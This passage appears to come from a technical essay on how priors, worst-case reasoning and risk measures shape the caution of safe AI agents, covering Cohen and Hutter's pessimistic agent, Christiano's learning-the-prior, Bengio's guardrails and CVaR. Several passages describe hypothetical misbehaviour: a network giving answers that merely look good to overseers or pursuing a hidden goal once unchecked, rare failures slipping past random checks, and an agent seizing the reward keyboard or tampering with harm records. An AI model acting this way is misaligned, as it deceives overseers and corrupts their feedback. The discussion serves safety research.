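Critics of expert priors mainly object that experts contradict one another and are overconfident, as Berger found with the engineers in his fuel-economy study. Subjectivists can respond by pooling opinions, weighting experts by their calibration or deliberately widening the prior, and these remedies affect initial caution differently.

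Suppose two experts disagree about how likely the action in the 999-loss example is to cause harm. The reassuring expert's beliefs about this probability are Beta(1,9999), with a mean of 1 in 10,000. The worried expert's are Beta(1,9), with a mean of 1 in 10. The table shows how many safe observations an agent that looks one step ahead needs before it first acts.

| Starting prior | Safe observations needed |
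|---|---|
| Reassuring expert alone | 0 |
| Worried expert alone | 991 |
| Equal average of the two | 86 |
| Average weighted 100 to 1 towards the reassuring expert | 1 |
| Average weighted 100 to 1 towards the worried expert | 618 |
| Geometric average of the two | 0 |

An equal average of the two experts' estimates makes the agent cautious at first, because the worried expert's estimate dominates the mean. But each safe outcome counts in favour of the reassuring expert, who thought it more likely. After 86 safe outcomes, the worried expert's share of the weight has fallen from one half to 9 per cent, and the agent acts. This is efficient if the reassuring expert is right. But if the true harm probability is 0.005, five times the agent's threshold, there is a 65 per cent chance that 86 trials pass without harm and the agent starts acting when it shouldn't.

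The result also depends on the averaging method. A geometric average multiplies the two densities and takes the square root, which here gives Beta(1,5004). Its mean is 0.0002, so the worried expert has no effect on the first decision.

Calibration weights can lengthen or shorten the cautious period, depending on which expert did better in the test. In the earlier example, one expert got a hundred times the weight of another because four more of the 20 true answers fell inside that expert's 90 per cent intervals. Here the same ratio determines whether the agent waits for one safe observation or 618. Four answers are weak grounds for such a large difference, especially if the calibration questions had nothing to do with rare accidents.

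Widening the prior is a direct response to overconfidence. If experts' errors follow a bell curve, intervals that contain the truth 36 per cent of the time must be about three and a half times as wide to contain it 90 per cent of the time. But Draper cautions that diffuse priors improve calibration only sometimes, and a wider prior doesn't always make an agent more cautious.

The simplest way to widen a Beta prior is to keep its mean and reduce its weight. If the mean is above the agent's threshold, this shortens the cautious period in proportion. If the mean is below the threshold, the agent still acts at once but reacts faster to harm. For example, if an action always does harm, an agent with a Beta(0.01,99.99) prior stops after one attempt, while an agent with a Beta(1,9999) prior stops after ten.

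Widening an expert's range in powers of ten can have the opposite effect. Suppose an expert's median harm probability is 1 in 10,000, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The mean is about 0.00027, so the agent acts immediately. Widening the range to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 keeps the same median but raises the mean to about 0.0035, so the agent refuses. This kind of widening is more useful to a designer who worries that the expert is too confident of safety, because it makes the agent give more weight to the chance that the expert has badly underestimated the danger.

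### A mentor's experience as a starting point

People often know how to avoid danger without being able to put a probability on it. An agent can learn some of this by watching a mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the agent's first N actions and then using the posterior as the agent's new prior.

They make the suggestion because their safety guarantee depends on the prior. Their agent plans for the worst of its most probable world models. For a broad class of events, they prove that the probability of the agent ever causing a given event for the first time is at most

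(1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

where β is the share of its beliefs that those models must cover, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world model μ, and c depends on the event. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million, the limit is useless unless β is extremely close to 1. If the mentor's actions raise that weight to one in ten, the limit becomes 100,000 times tighter.

The number c compares the prior weight of the true model with that of a copy that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. As with the dogmatic prior, the record fits both models equally well until the event happens, so if the mentor never causes it, c stays the same however large N is. The original prior therefore still determines the odds between "safe" and "disastrous" for anything the mentor never tries.

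Suppose a mentor opens a blue valve 2,000 times without harm and never touches a red one. An agent that began with a separate uniform prior over each valve's probability of harm now has a mean estimate of 1 in 2,002 for the blue valve and opens it without hesitation. Its estimate for the red valve is still one half. The blue valve's record can lower that estimate if the agent's prior links the two valves, for example by assuming that valves from the same factory have similar failure rates.

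In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent does not treat the mentor's avoidance of the red valve as a warning, because its world models predict only observations and rewards, while a separate set of models predicts the mentor's choices. A designer could link the two so that avoidance counts as evidence of harm. If the mentor would certainly avoid a harmful valve and has a 50% chance of avoiding a harmless one for other reasons, then seeing the mentor avoid the valve doubles the odds that it is harmful. Further days of avoidance add no evidence if the mentor has the same reason every day.

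A mentor's skill can also make an agent overconfident. If the mentor opens the blue valve only when the pressure is low, an agent whose models leave out pressure may open it when the pressure is high. Designers also cannot always rely on the mentor to step in. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never stumble into it.

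### Christiano's proposal to learn the prior

Some data sets are too large for any expert or mentor to absorb. In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a method in which people judge which explanations are plausible and a machine works through the data.

Christiano starts from the idea that a neural network already has an implicit prior. Many functions can fit its training data equally well, and its architecture and training method make some more likely to emerge than others. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The rule "white pixels in the bottom half mean husky" fits these photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". A person finds the second far more plausible, but a network may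 learn the first and then fail on a husky on grass. An agent learning from an industrial plant's records could make the same mistake. If workers had opened a valve only on cold days, "this valve is safe" and "this valve is safe when cold" would fit the records equally well, and the prior would determine what the agent does on a hot day.

Christiano argues that this is a safety problem as well as a source of errors. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, people will want answers they cannot check. A network might learn to give accurate answers, or answers that look good to its overseers, which may be simpler. It might also learn some unrelated goal for which accurate predictions are useful during training, then stop predicting accurately once nobody can check or correct it.

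Christiano makes a related argument about universal priors. A short program can describe a reasoner that has goals and uses a better prior than program length. With limited data, this reasoner may predict well enough to dominate the mixture, and its goals may then affect the predictions. He thinks it is unclear how serious these problems are in practice. He would prefer to give the system a good enough prior from the start, so that a reasoner inside it has no advantage.

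The method needs a set of background notes, Z, that a person can use to make predictions. Let D be the existing data, made up of questions x with known answers y. The machine searches for the notes that maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts them would give to the correct answer. The sum runs over all of D. Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the posterior in Bayes' rule. People cannot judge every set of notes or every example, so they judge a sample, often by comparing pairs, and networks learn to imitate their judgements.

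People then use the best notes to answer a random sample of the new questions, and another network learns to imitate those answers. This network answers the rest, which come from the same source as its training sample. Generalising from old conditions to new ones, such as from snow to grass or from cold days to hot ones, depends on human judgement.

### Objections to learning the prior

Barnes calls the method a research proposal and not yet an algorithm, and said in an interview with Filan (2021) that no version she had in mind seemed likely to work. One difficulty is choosing a form for the notes. Long texts are hard to search through, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may not fit into words. Barnes considers instead using a neural network with written labels on its parts, but the labels can be wrong. For example, calling a snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the training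 photographs perfectly, and to catch the error people would have to notice that the part ignores ears and fur. Christiano later came to think that the notes would need to reflect the structure of an ordinary trained network. If so, the proposal depends on progress in understanding how such networks work internally.

Another objection concerns Prior(Z). In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving doubts that people can assign a probability to a huge body of statements, since they struggle to give calibrated probabilities even for one. The difficulty is that the joint probability depends on how the statements are related. If 1,000 statements each have a probability of 99 per cent, the probability that all are true is 99 per cent if they are paraphrases of one another, but about 0.004 per cent if they are independent.

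Checking statements in pairs is not enough to determine the probability that all of them are true, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Take the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each has a probability of one half, each pair has a probability of one quarter, and all three are true together one quarter of the time. Replacing the last statement with "2 or 3" leaves the individual and pairwise probabilities the same, but all three can never be true together. Rohin Shah suggests having two AI systems debate the probability of the notes, splitting the notes into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the disagreement. Irving replies that nobody has shown what such a debate would look like or whether a person could judge it. He still hopes that judgements about small groups of statements could be accurate enough if the system leaves a margin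 for error.

An agent's initial caution also depends on whether Z is a single best explanation or a spread of possibilities. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reads the formula as selecting one best set of notes, although Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty. Suppose the best notes have a posterior probability of 60 per cent and describe a valve as harmless, while the other 40 per cent goes to notes that describe it as leaking one time in ten. An agent that uses only the best notes opens the valve, while one that averages over both sets estimates a 4 per cent chance of a leak and leaves it shut because it has 999 units to lose.

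Finally, the network that imitates people still has its own implicit prior. It could learn a different goal and give human-like answers only while they serve that goal. Random checks would catch frequent departures from human-like answers but could miss rare ones. Suppose a network gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers then has a 90 per cent chance of containing no disastrous ones, but 10,000 further questions have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Christiano accepts that failures this rare need a separate remedy.

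## The view that the agent should act on the worst plausible hypothesis

An agent that averaged the opinions of a reassuring expert and a worried one acted after 86 safe observations, by which time it had largely dismissed the worried expert. Some theorists object to averaging when a mistake could be irreversible. They want the agent to work out how badly each plan would turn out under every hypothesis that is still plausible, and choose the plan with the best worst case.

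### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this idea its standard form in 1989. Their decision-maker starts with a set C of priors, because the evidence gives no grounds for choosing just one. The value of an action f is its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[ u(f) ]

The decision-maker picks the action with the highest V. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. They use the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for uncertainty that nobody can express in exact probabilities.

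The maxmin rule accounts for a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior produces both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. An agent that follows maxmin has both preferences, because the worst-case chances of winning are one third for red, zero for black, two thirds for "black or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow".

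Learning from evidence is harder with a set of priors than with a single one. Suppose someone bets on "black or yellow", learns that the ball is not yellow, and can then choose again between red and black. If they update each prior separately by Bayes' rule, the worst-case chance is one third for red and zero for black, so they switch to red, even though they had originally planned to stay with black if this happened.

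Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use an update rule that prevents such reversals. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot model their whole world. Each member of the agent's set is a weighted probability distribution μ plus an offset b, and it values a return f as

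λ × E_μ[f] + b

When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds to b what those outcomes would have contributed. If k of the 60 unknown balls are black, the yellow ones contributed (60 − k)/90. A bet on red is now worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is one third at worst. A bet on black is worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is two thirds for every k, so the agent stays with black. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

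Maxmin requires choosing a set of priors instead of a single one. If the set contained every Beta prior, then after any number of safe outcomes some prior in it would still put the mean harm probability above 0.001, so the agent in the 999-loss example would never act. A common way to limit the set is to include only mixtures of a stated prior with a small share of any other prior, which is called a contamination class.

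### Worst prior or worst hypothesis

Gilboa and Schmeidler take the worst case over several priors. The AI designs of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues each use a single prior and take the worst case over its more probable hypotheses. The two approaches respond differently to evidence, as the example of the reassuring and worried experts shows.

If each expert's opinion is a separate prior, the agent updates both and waits until even the worried expert would act. If the opinions are two hypotheses with equal prior weight, each safe outcome shifts weight towards the reassuring expert. An agent that ignores the least probable 5 per cent of its beliefs then ignores the worried expert after 165 safe outcomes. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent sees no harm before it first acts, if the true harm probability is 0.005, five times the agent's threshold.

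| Rule | Safe observations before the agent acts | Chance of acting when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two experts | 86 | 65% |
| Worst hypothesis, ignoring the least probable 5% | 165 | 44% |
| Worst hypothesis, ignoring the least probable 1% | 969 | 0.8% |
| Worst prior | 991 | 0.7% |

The agent's caution depends heavily on the cut-off for ignoring hypotheses. At 5 per cent, the agent is only somewhat more cautious than one that averages over them, while at 1 per cent it waits almost as long as one that never dismisses the worried expert.

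### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for environments that may depend on the whole history and may contain traps. It has one prior over world models and another over mentor models, which are guesses about how the mentor chooses actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do the values of policies. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, it does the following:

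1. It updates both sets of beliefs by Bayes' rule, learning about the mentor only from the steps at which the mentor acted.
2. It ranks the world models by posterior weight and lists them from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
3. It finds each policy's lowest value in any listed model and picks the policy for which this is highest. Y is that policy's lowest value.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
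5. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the sampled mentor would earn 0.7 while the agent's policy would earn 0.3 in its worst case, there is a 20 per cent chance that the mentor acts. When Y is 0, every policy is worthless in at least one listed world, so the agent always defers to the mentor. Its designers have to keep the real rewards above some positive minimum, so that the agent considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one. Cohen and Hutter prove that Y is then 0 only finitely often.

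An agent with β near 0 considers only its most probable model, which can make it less cautious than an agent that averages over all its models. Raising β adds less probable models, any of which can lower a policy's worst-case value.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the pessimistic agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit and include no figure for how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

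### Why it respects precedent

The main safety result is that, for any event E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never be the first to cause E, even if its designers never described E to it. An event is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "somebody has just opened the red valve".

The proof relies on μ_E, a copy of the true world model μ except that it gives zero reward forever once E happens. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent considers every world model that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits. If a computer can also check for E within suitable limits, μ_E is one of those models. Its prior weight is c_E × w(μ) for some positive number c_E, and its posterior stays at c_E times the posterior of μ until E happens.

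Next, the proof limits the chance that the posterior of the truth falls far. When μ generates the data, the expected value of 1 / w(μ | history) does not rise from one step to the next. This reciprocal behaves like a share price from which no buyer can expect to profit. If the price had more than a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting level, a buyer could profit on average by waiting to sell at that level. The posterior of the truth therefore has at most a one in k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its prior weight.

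The models missing from the agent's list have a combined posterior below 1 − β, so any model with a posterior of at least 1 − β must be on it. While the copy is on the list, any policy whose next action would cause E has a worst case of 0. The agent prefers a policy with a better worst case if there is one; otherwise Y is 0 and the mentor decides. In both cases, the agent does not cause E.

This reasoning can fail only if the posterior of the truth falls to (1 − β) / c_E. Dividing by the prior weight gives 1/k, which yields the limit quoted earlier, written here as a probability of success:

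P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. One value of β also covers many events at once, because they all depend on the same posterior. If the posterior stays high enough to protect against one event, it also protects against every other event with an equal or larger c_E.

The theorem does not stop the mentor from causing E, and once the mentor has done so, the theorem no longer guards against E. It also concerns events that an action completes immediately. In an online post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen notes that "taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is itself an event, so the theorem can cover delayed harm. But checking for that event may take far more computing time than checking for E, which may put the event outside the theorem's limits.

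### What the prior does in the bound

Suppose the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. The true world model has a prior weight of one in a million, and the copy's weight is a thousandth of that. They then need

1 − β = 0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹¹

The agent has to plan for any world model with a posterior of at least one in a hundred billion.

Even with a cut-off this small, the agent can sometimes rule out a false model after a few hundred observations. Suppose it has only two models, with equal prior weight. In the true model a valve never leaks, and in the rival it leaks one time in ten. The agent removes the rival from its list after the mentor has opened the valve safely 28 times if the cut-off, 1 − β, is 0.05, and 241 times if it is 10⁻¹¹. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically as the cut-off shrinks. But if the mentor never opens the valve, the rival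 stays on the list.

Under a universal prior, protection also depends on the length of the event's description, because the program for the copy needs extra bits to recognise E and switch off the reward. The figure of one thousandth for c_E corresponds to about ten extra bits. If describing the event takes 100 bits, roughly twelve characters of ordinary text, c_E is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and 1 − β has to be about 8 × 10⁻³⁹.

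These are only the extra bits needed to define the event in a program that already describes the world. A world model that tracks people might need few extra bits for "somebody dies", while a disaster with many technical conditions could need thousands. The designers cannot calculate the number of bits exactly, so they cannot be sure that a given β protects against the disasters they fear most.

Ebtekar and Cohen remove one of the prior's two effects in their 2026 agent. The agent averages over its world models in the ordinary way, but those models allow for a reward of −L, far below any reward that actually occurs. A mentor takes over if the best value the agent expects is −1 or less. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects an event E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. This condition does not depend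 on the prior weight of the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen call the 2020 bound looser because it depends on the environment's complexity. Each extra bit in K(E) still doubles the penalty that the agent has to consider possible.

### An upper limit on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to a guardrail that checks another agent's proposed actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can approve a harmful action if the member with the correct theory is outvoted. The committee's highest harm estimate is never below the correct one, but relying on it would let a single member with an implausible theory veto every action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories with enough posterior weight.

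It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Let P(i*) be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designers accept. If

α < δ × P(i*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory that the guardrail keeps

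The proof again uses the fact that the true theory's posterior rarely falls far below its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, this posterior never drops below δ × P(i*). α is smaller than this bound, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, α has to be below 10⁻⁸.

This bound holds even when the data depend on earlier events, including the agent's own actions. When observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result that does not need α. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm estimate. After enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, but the result gives no way to tell when that point has been reached.

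If α is too large, the guardrail can be less cautious than an agent that averages the theories' harm estimates, weighted by their posteriors. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90, 8 and 2 per cent and give harm probabilities of 0, 0.0005 and 0.1. The average is about 0.002, so an averaging agent with a threshold of 0.001 rejects the action. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the third theory and allows the action, because the highest remaining estimate is 0.0005. With α = 0.01, it keeps the third theory and rejects the action.

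### Tampering with rewards and records

Considering the worst case may also discourage an agent from corrupting its own feedback. Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent whose operators type in its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and the hypothesis that it depends on which keys somebody presses. If the second is right, the agent does best by seizing the keyboard. An agent that averages over the hypotheses has a reason to try this, because it would learn which one is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses values the plan at no more than it would be worth under the first, which is presumably little because the operators would be unhappy.

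They offer this only as an informal argument. Cohen suspects that it works at much lower values of β than reliable protection against human extinction would require.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about records of harm. The theories "this action causes harm" and "this action leads to a record of harm" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both. If tampering with the records is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

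### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulation of a gambling machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden reward vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible vectors. Each pull pays the number of rewarded features on that arm plus random noise, and the agent favours arms that it expects to pay well.

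The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold set at about the best arm's average reward, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and varied C, the highest probability of harm that a guardrail accepts.

| What the guardrail compares with C | Explosions | Reward |
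|---|---|---|
| Harm under the true theory (a cheat, for comparison) | Near zero for small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average harm over the posterior | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Worst kept theory, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then reduced by early explosions |
| Worst kept theory, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average, sometimes higher and sometimes lower |
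| Worst kept theory, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Theory with the highest product of weight and harm | Few | Low |

Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at C = 0.1 because small risks accumulate over an episode. If every pull has a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, an episode of 25 pulls has a 93 per cent chance of at least one.

The theorem's guarantee covers only very small values of α here. The true vector has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 5 per cent chance of failure requires α to be below 0.00005. In a separate test without a guardrail, when α was large, the highest estimate exceeded the true harm far more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because it overestimated the risk of safer arms. But it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of one half.

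The worst-case guardrails did not clearly beat the posterior average in this experiment. However, the simulation drew each hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and a posterior average is hard to improve on when the prior is exactly right. The experiment did not test how the guardrails compare when the prior is wrong, and the possibility of a wrong prior is the main reason for using a worst case.

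### Overcaution

Critics of worst-case reasoning argue that an agent safe enough to trust may be too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 tests, in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good. In the post about their agent, Cohen also writes that if β is high enough for confidence in the agent's safety, the agent might not be able to do much better than a person. Rohin Shah replied to the post that it is unclear whether any method that ignores the difference between good and bad changes can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful.

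Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has the same difficulty. It treats good and bad novelties alike, so if an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never be able to produce it. They also give an upper limit on how often it has to defer for safety. If γ is the discount factor, the expected number of such steps is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w(μ))

With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) of one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. Protecting against an event whose description is ten bits longer multiplies both L and the limit by about a thousand. The actual number of steps could be far lower. Because the limit is finite, the agent eventually acts for itself at almost every step.

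The usual reply to the charge of overcaution is to supply a better mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) supports this approach by proving that an agent that can ask a mentor for help obtains high reward in Markov decision processes where some mistakes are permanent. To obtain high reward, the agent must be effective as well as avoid catastrophe.

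That reply is convincing for tasks that people already do safely and want a machine to do more often or more consistently. But if no mentor has attempted a task, somebody still has to decide which untested actions are worth the risk.

### Finding the worst plausible theory

Both designs require far more computation than ordinary prediction. The pessimistic agent has to rank an infinite class of world models and then compare every policy in each model on its list. Cohen and Hutter describe an approximate algorithm, but it is practical only for very simple classes of models. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior.

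They propose training neural networks to do most of this work in advance. One network would estimate the posterior, and another would learn to generate theories that are plausible and alarming. Cohen suggests a similar shortcut in which an adversary receives the agent's plan and looks for a simple world model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the plan.

With these approximations, the search may miss the true theory. The highest harm estimate it finds may then be too low, and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to find ones whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

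LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is working on a guardrail of this kind called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the guardrail estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This keeps some of the worst-case approach, since violating a single interpretation can be enough to break the rule. The guardrail could also reject questions whose premises are extremely improbable, because its estimates become unreliable for such questions.

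*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that averages over the posterior instead of using the worst plausible hypothesis. This version estimates the probability p of a harmful event if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts about the same as a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, since each roughly doubles the odds. The method assumes that withholding an answer is a safe default.

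The main theorem in the 2026 analysis by Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a dangerous, coordinated way. It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which depends on the prior and the data. The analysis leaves open whether that posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If the prior gives too little weight to a real danger and the data do not correct it, even a predictor that reproduces the posterior perfectly will underestimate that danger.

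### A true model with no prior weight

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and the 2024 guardrail both require the prior to give the true model some weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. A process produces one of two results at random, each half the time, but the agent considers only two theories, which give the first result a probability of p or 1 − p. The agent starts with even odds between them, and its posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

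Considering the worst plausible case does not help when every theory the agent still considers is too optimistic. Suppose an action does harm half the time, but the agent has only two theories, which put the chance of harm at 10 per cent and 90 per cent. Each safe outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 10 per cent theory by nine, and each harmful one divides them by nine. If 100 trials produce 55 safe outcomes and 45 harmful ones, the odds in favour of that theory are about 3.5 billion to one. A guardrail with α of one in a million then drops the 90 per cent theory and puts the risk at 10 per cent, a fifth of the true figure.

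Defenders can enlarge the class of hypotheses. A universal prior excludes the true environment only if no program can describe it. But the true environment may then have a very small weight, which pushes β towards 1 and α towards 0 and makes the agent more timid and harder to compute. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial theories that describe only what matters for a decision, as people do when they think cautiously about what could go wrong. The prior would then not need to include a correct model of everything, but nobody has yet derived the corresponding bounds.

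Infra-Bayesianism is a more radical reply. Its supporters argue that an agent can never hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. The agent's hypotheses can therefore leave some matters open, and the agent plans for the worst way they could turn out. It can still assign probabilities to the hypotheses and average over them where it has grounds to. Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind for simple decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) than standard learning agents.

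An infra-Bayesian agent does not need a precise probability for every possibility, but its designer still decides which possibilities to include and which of them to average. If its set of hypotheses leaves out a real danger, the agent has no more reason to avoid that danger than an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior gives it zero probability.

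## The view that caution belongs in the objective, and whether observers can tell

So far, an agent's caution has come from its prior or from which hypotheses it plans for. Another view puts caution in the agent's objective. The agent would expect a valve to leak as often as it really does, but its objective would penalize leaks heavily or give bad outcomes extra weight.

### Why keep caution out of the beliefs

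The main argument is that people use an agent's forecasts for more than one decision. Suppose a valve leaks once in 1,000 openings, and the designers choose a prior that makes the agent expect one leak in 100. This makes the agent slower to open the valve, as they intended. But a manager who uses the same forecast to plan for 10,000 openings a year will prepare for 100 leaks instead of 10. An engineer who doesn't know about the built-in safety margin may add another.

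Pessimistic beliefs can also make an agent rash. Suppose a tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the agent can prevent this by releasing gas over a neighbouring site, which would cause a loss of 5 units. The expected loss from waiting is 1 unit, so the agent should wait. If its prior puts the chance of a burst at 1 in 100, the agent calculates an expected loss of 10 units from waiting and releases the gas. Designers who exaggerate a danger therefore have to consider every decision that depends on it.

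Changing the objective avoids both problems. In the 999-loss example, a risk-neutral agent acts when it puts the probability of harm below 1 in 1,000. Suppose its estimate is 1 in 2,000 and the designers want it to refuse. They can raise the loss above 1,999, add a constraint that forbids any action with a probability of harm above 1 in 10,000, or use a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. All three changes leave the agent's estimate at 1 in 2,000.

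Some of these methods are easier to use than others. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) point out that the usual constraint limits only the expected cost, and that it is unclear how to set cost penalties to get the desired aversion to risk, so they prefer a risk measure.

The argument from accuracy is weaker for actions that nobody has tried. A record of ten thousand valve openings would show whether a forecast was accurate, but before the first opening there is no record to check the forecast against. A designer who puts all the caution in the objective still needs a prior from some source, such as a formal rule or experts, and the goal of accuracy doesn't determine whether to use the uniform or the Jeffreys prior.

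### Conditional value at risk

If α is the fraction of worst cases that conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over, and Z is the total reward, or return, the formal definition is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ

where VaR_γ(Z), the value at risk, is the lowest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least γ. The integral adds up the returns in the worst fraction α, and dividing by α gives their average. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Lower values of α make the agent more risk-averse.

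For example, suppose a plan returns −10 with probability 5 per cent, 2 with probability 45 per cent and 6 with probability 50 per cent. Its average return is 3.4, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it to a sure return of 2. In the worst tenth of cases, the plan returns −10 half the time and 2 the other half, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −4, and an agent that maximises CVaR takes the sure 2. At α = 0.5 the plan's CVaR is 0.8, so the agent still takes the sure 2.

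In the 999-loss example, let p be the agent's mean harm probability. As long as p is no larger than α, the worst fraction α of cases contains all the harmful ones, so

CVaR_α = 1 − 1000p/α

The agent acts when p, the probability of harm, is below α/1000. With α = 0.1, it waits until p is below 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk-neutral threshold.

### Risk-averse planning with an uncertain model

An agent that plans many steps ahead doesn't know which world model is true, and even the true model leaves some things to chance. Rigter and colleagues illustrate these two kinds of uncertainty with an automated taxi. At the start of the day, the taxi doesn't know which roads are busy, but it learns this as it drives. Even when it knows the traffic perfectly, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings cause random delays. The direct route through the city is fastest on average, but bad traffic and bad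 luck at the lights can combine to make it extremely slow.

Earlier methods usually handled one kind of uncertainty at a time. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive process, where the agent plans over its physical situation and what it will have learned. The spread of possible returns therefore reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

They turn the problem into a game against an imaginary adversary. After each of the agent's moves, the adversary changes the probabilities of what happens next to make things worse for the agent. Its budget for these changes, y, starts at α. The adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by any number ξ up to 1/y, provided that the probabilities still sum to one, and y then becomes y × ξ. With α = 0.1, making a bad outcome five times as likely raises y to 0.5, so the adversary can at most double the probability of the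 next one. Playing optimally against this adversary gives the same result as maximising CVaR.

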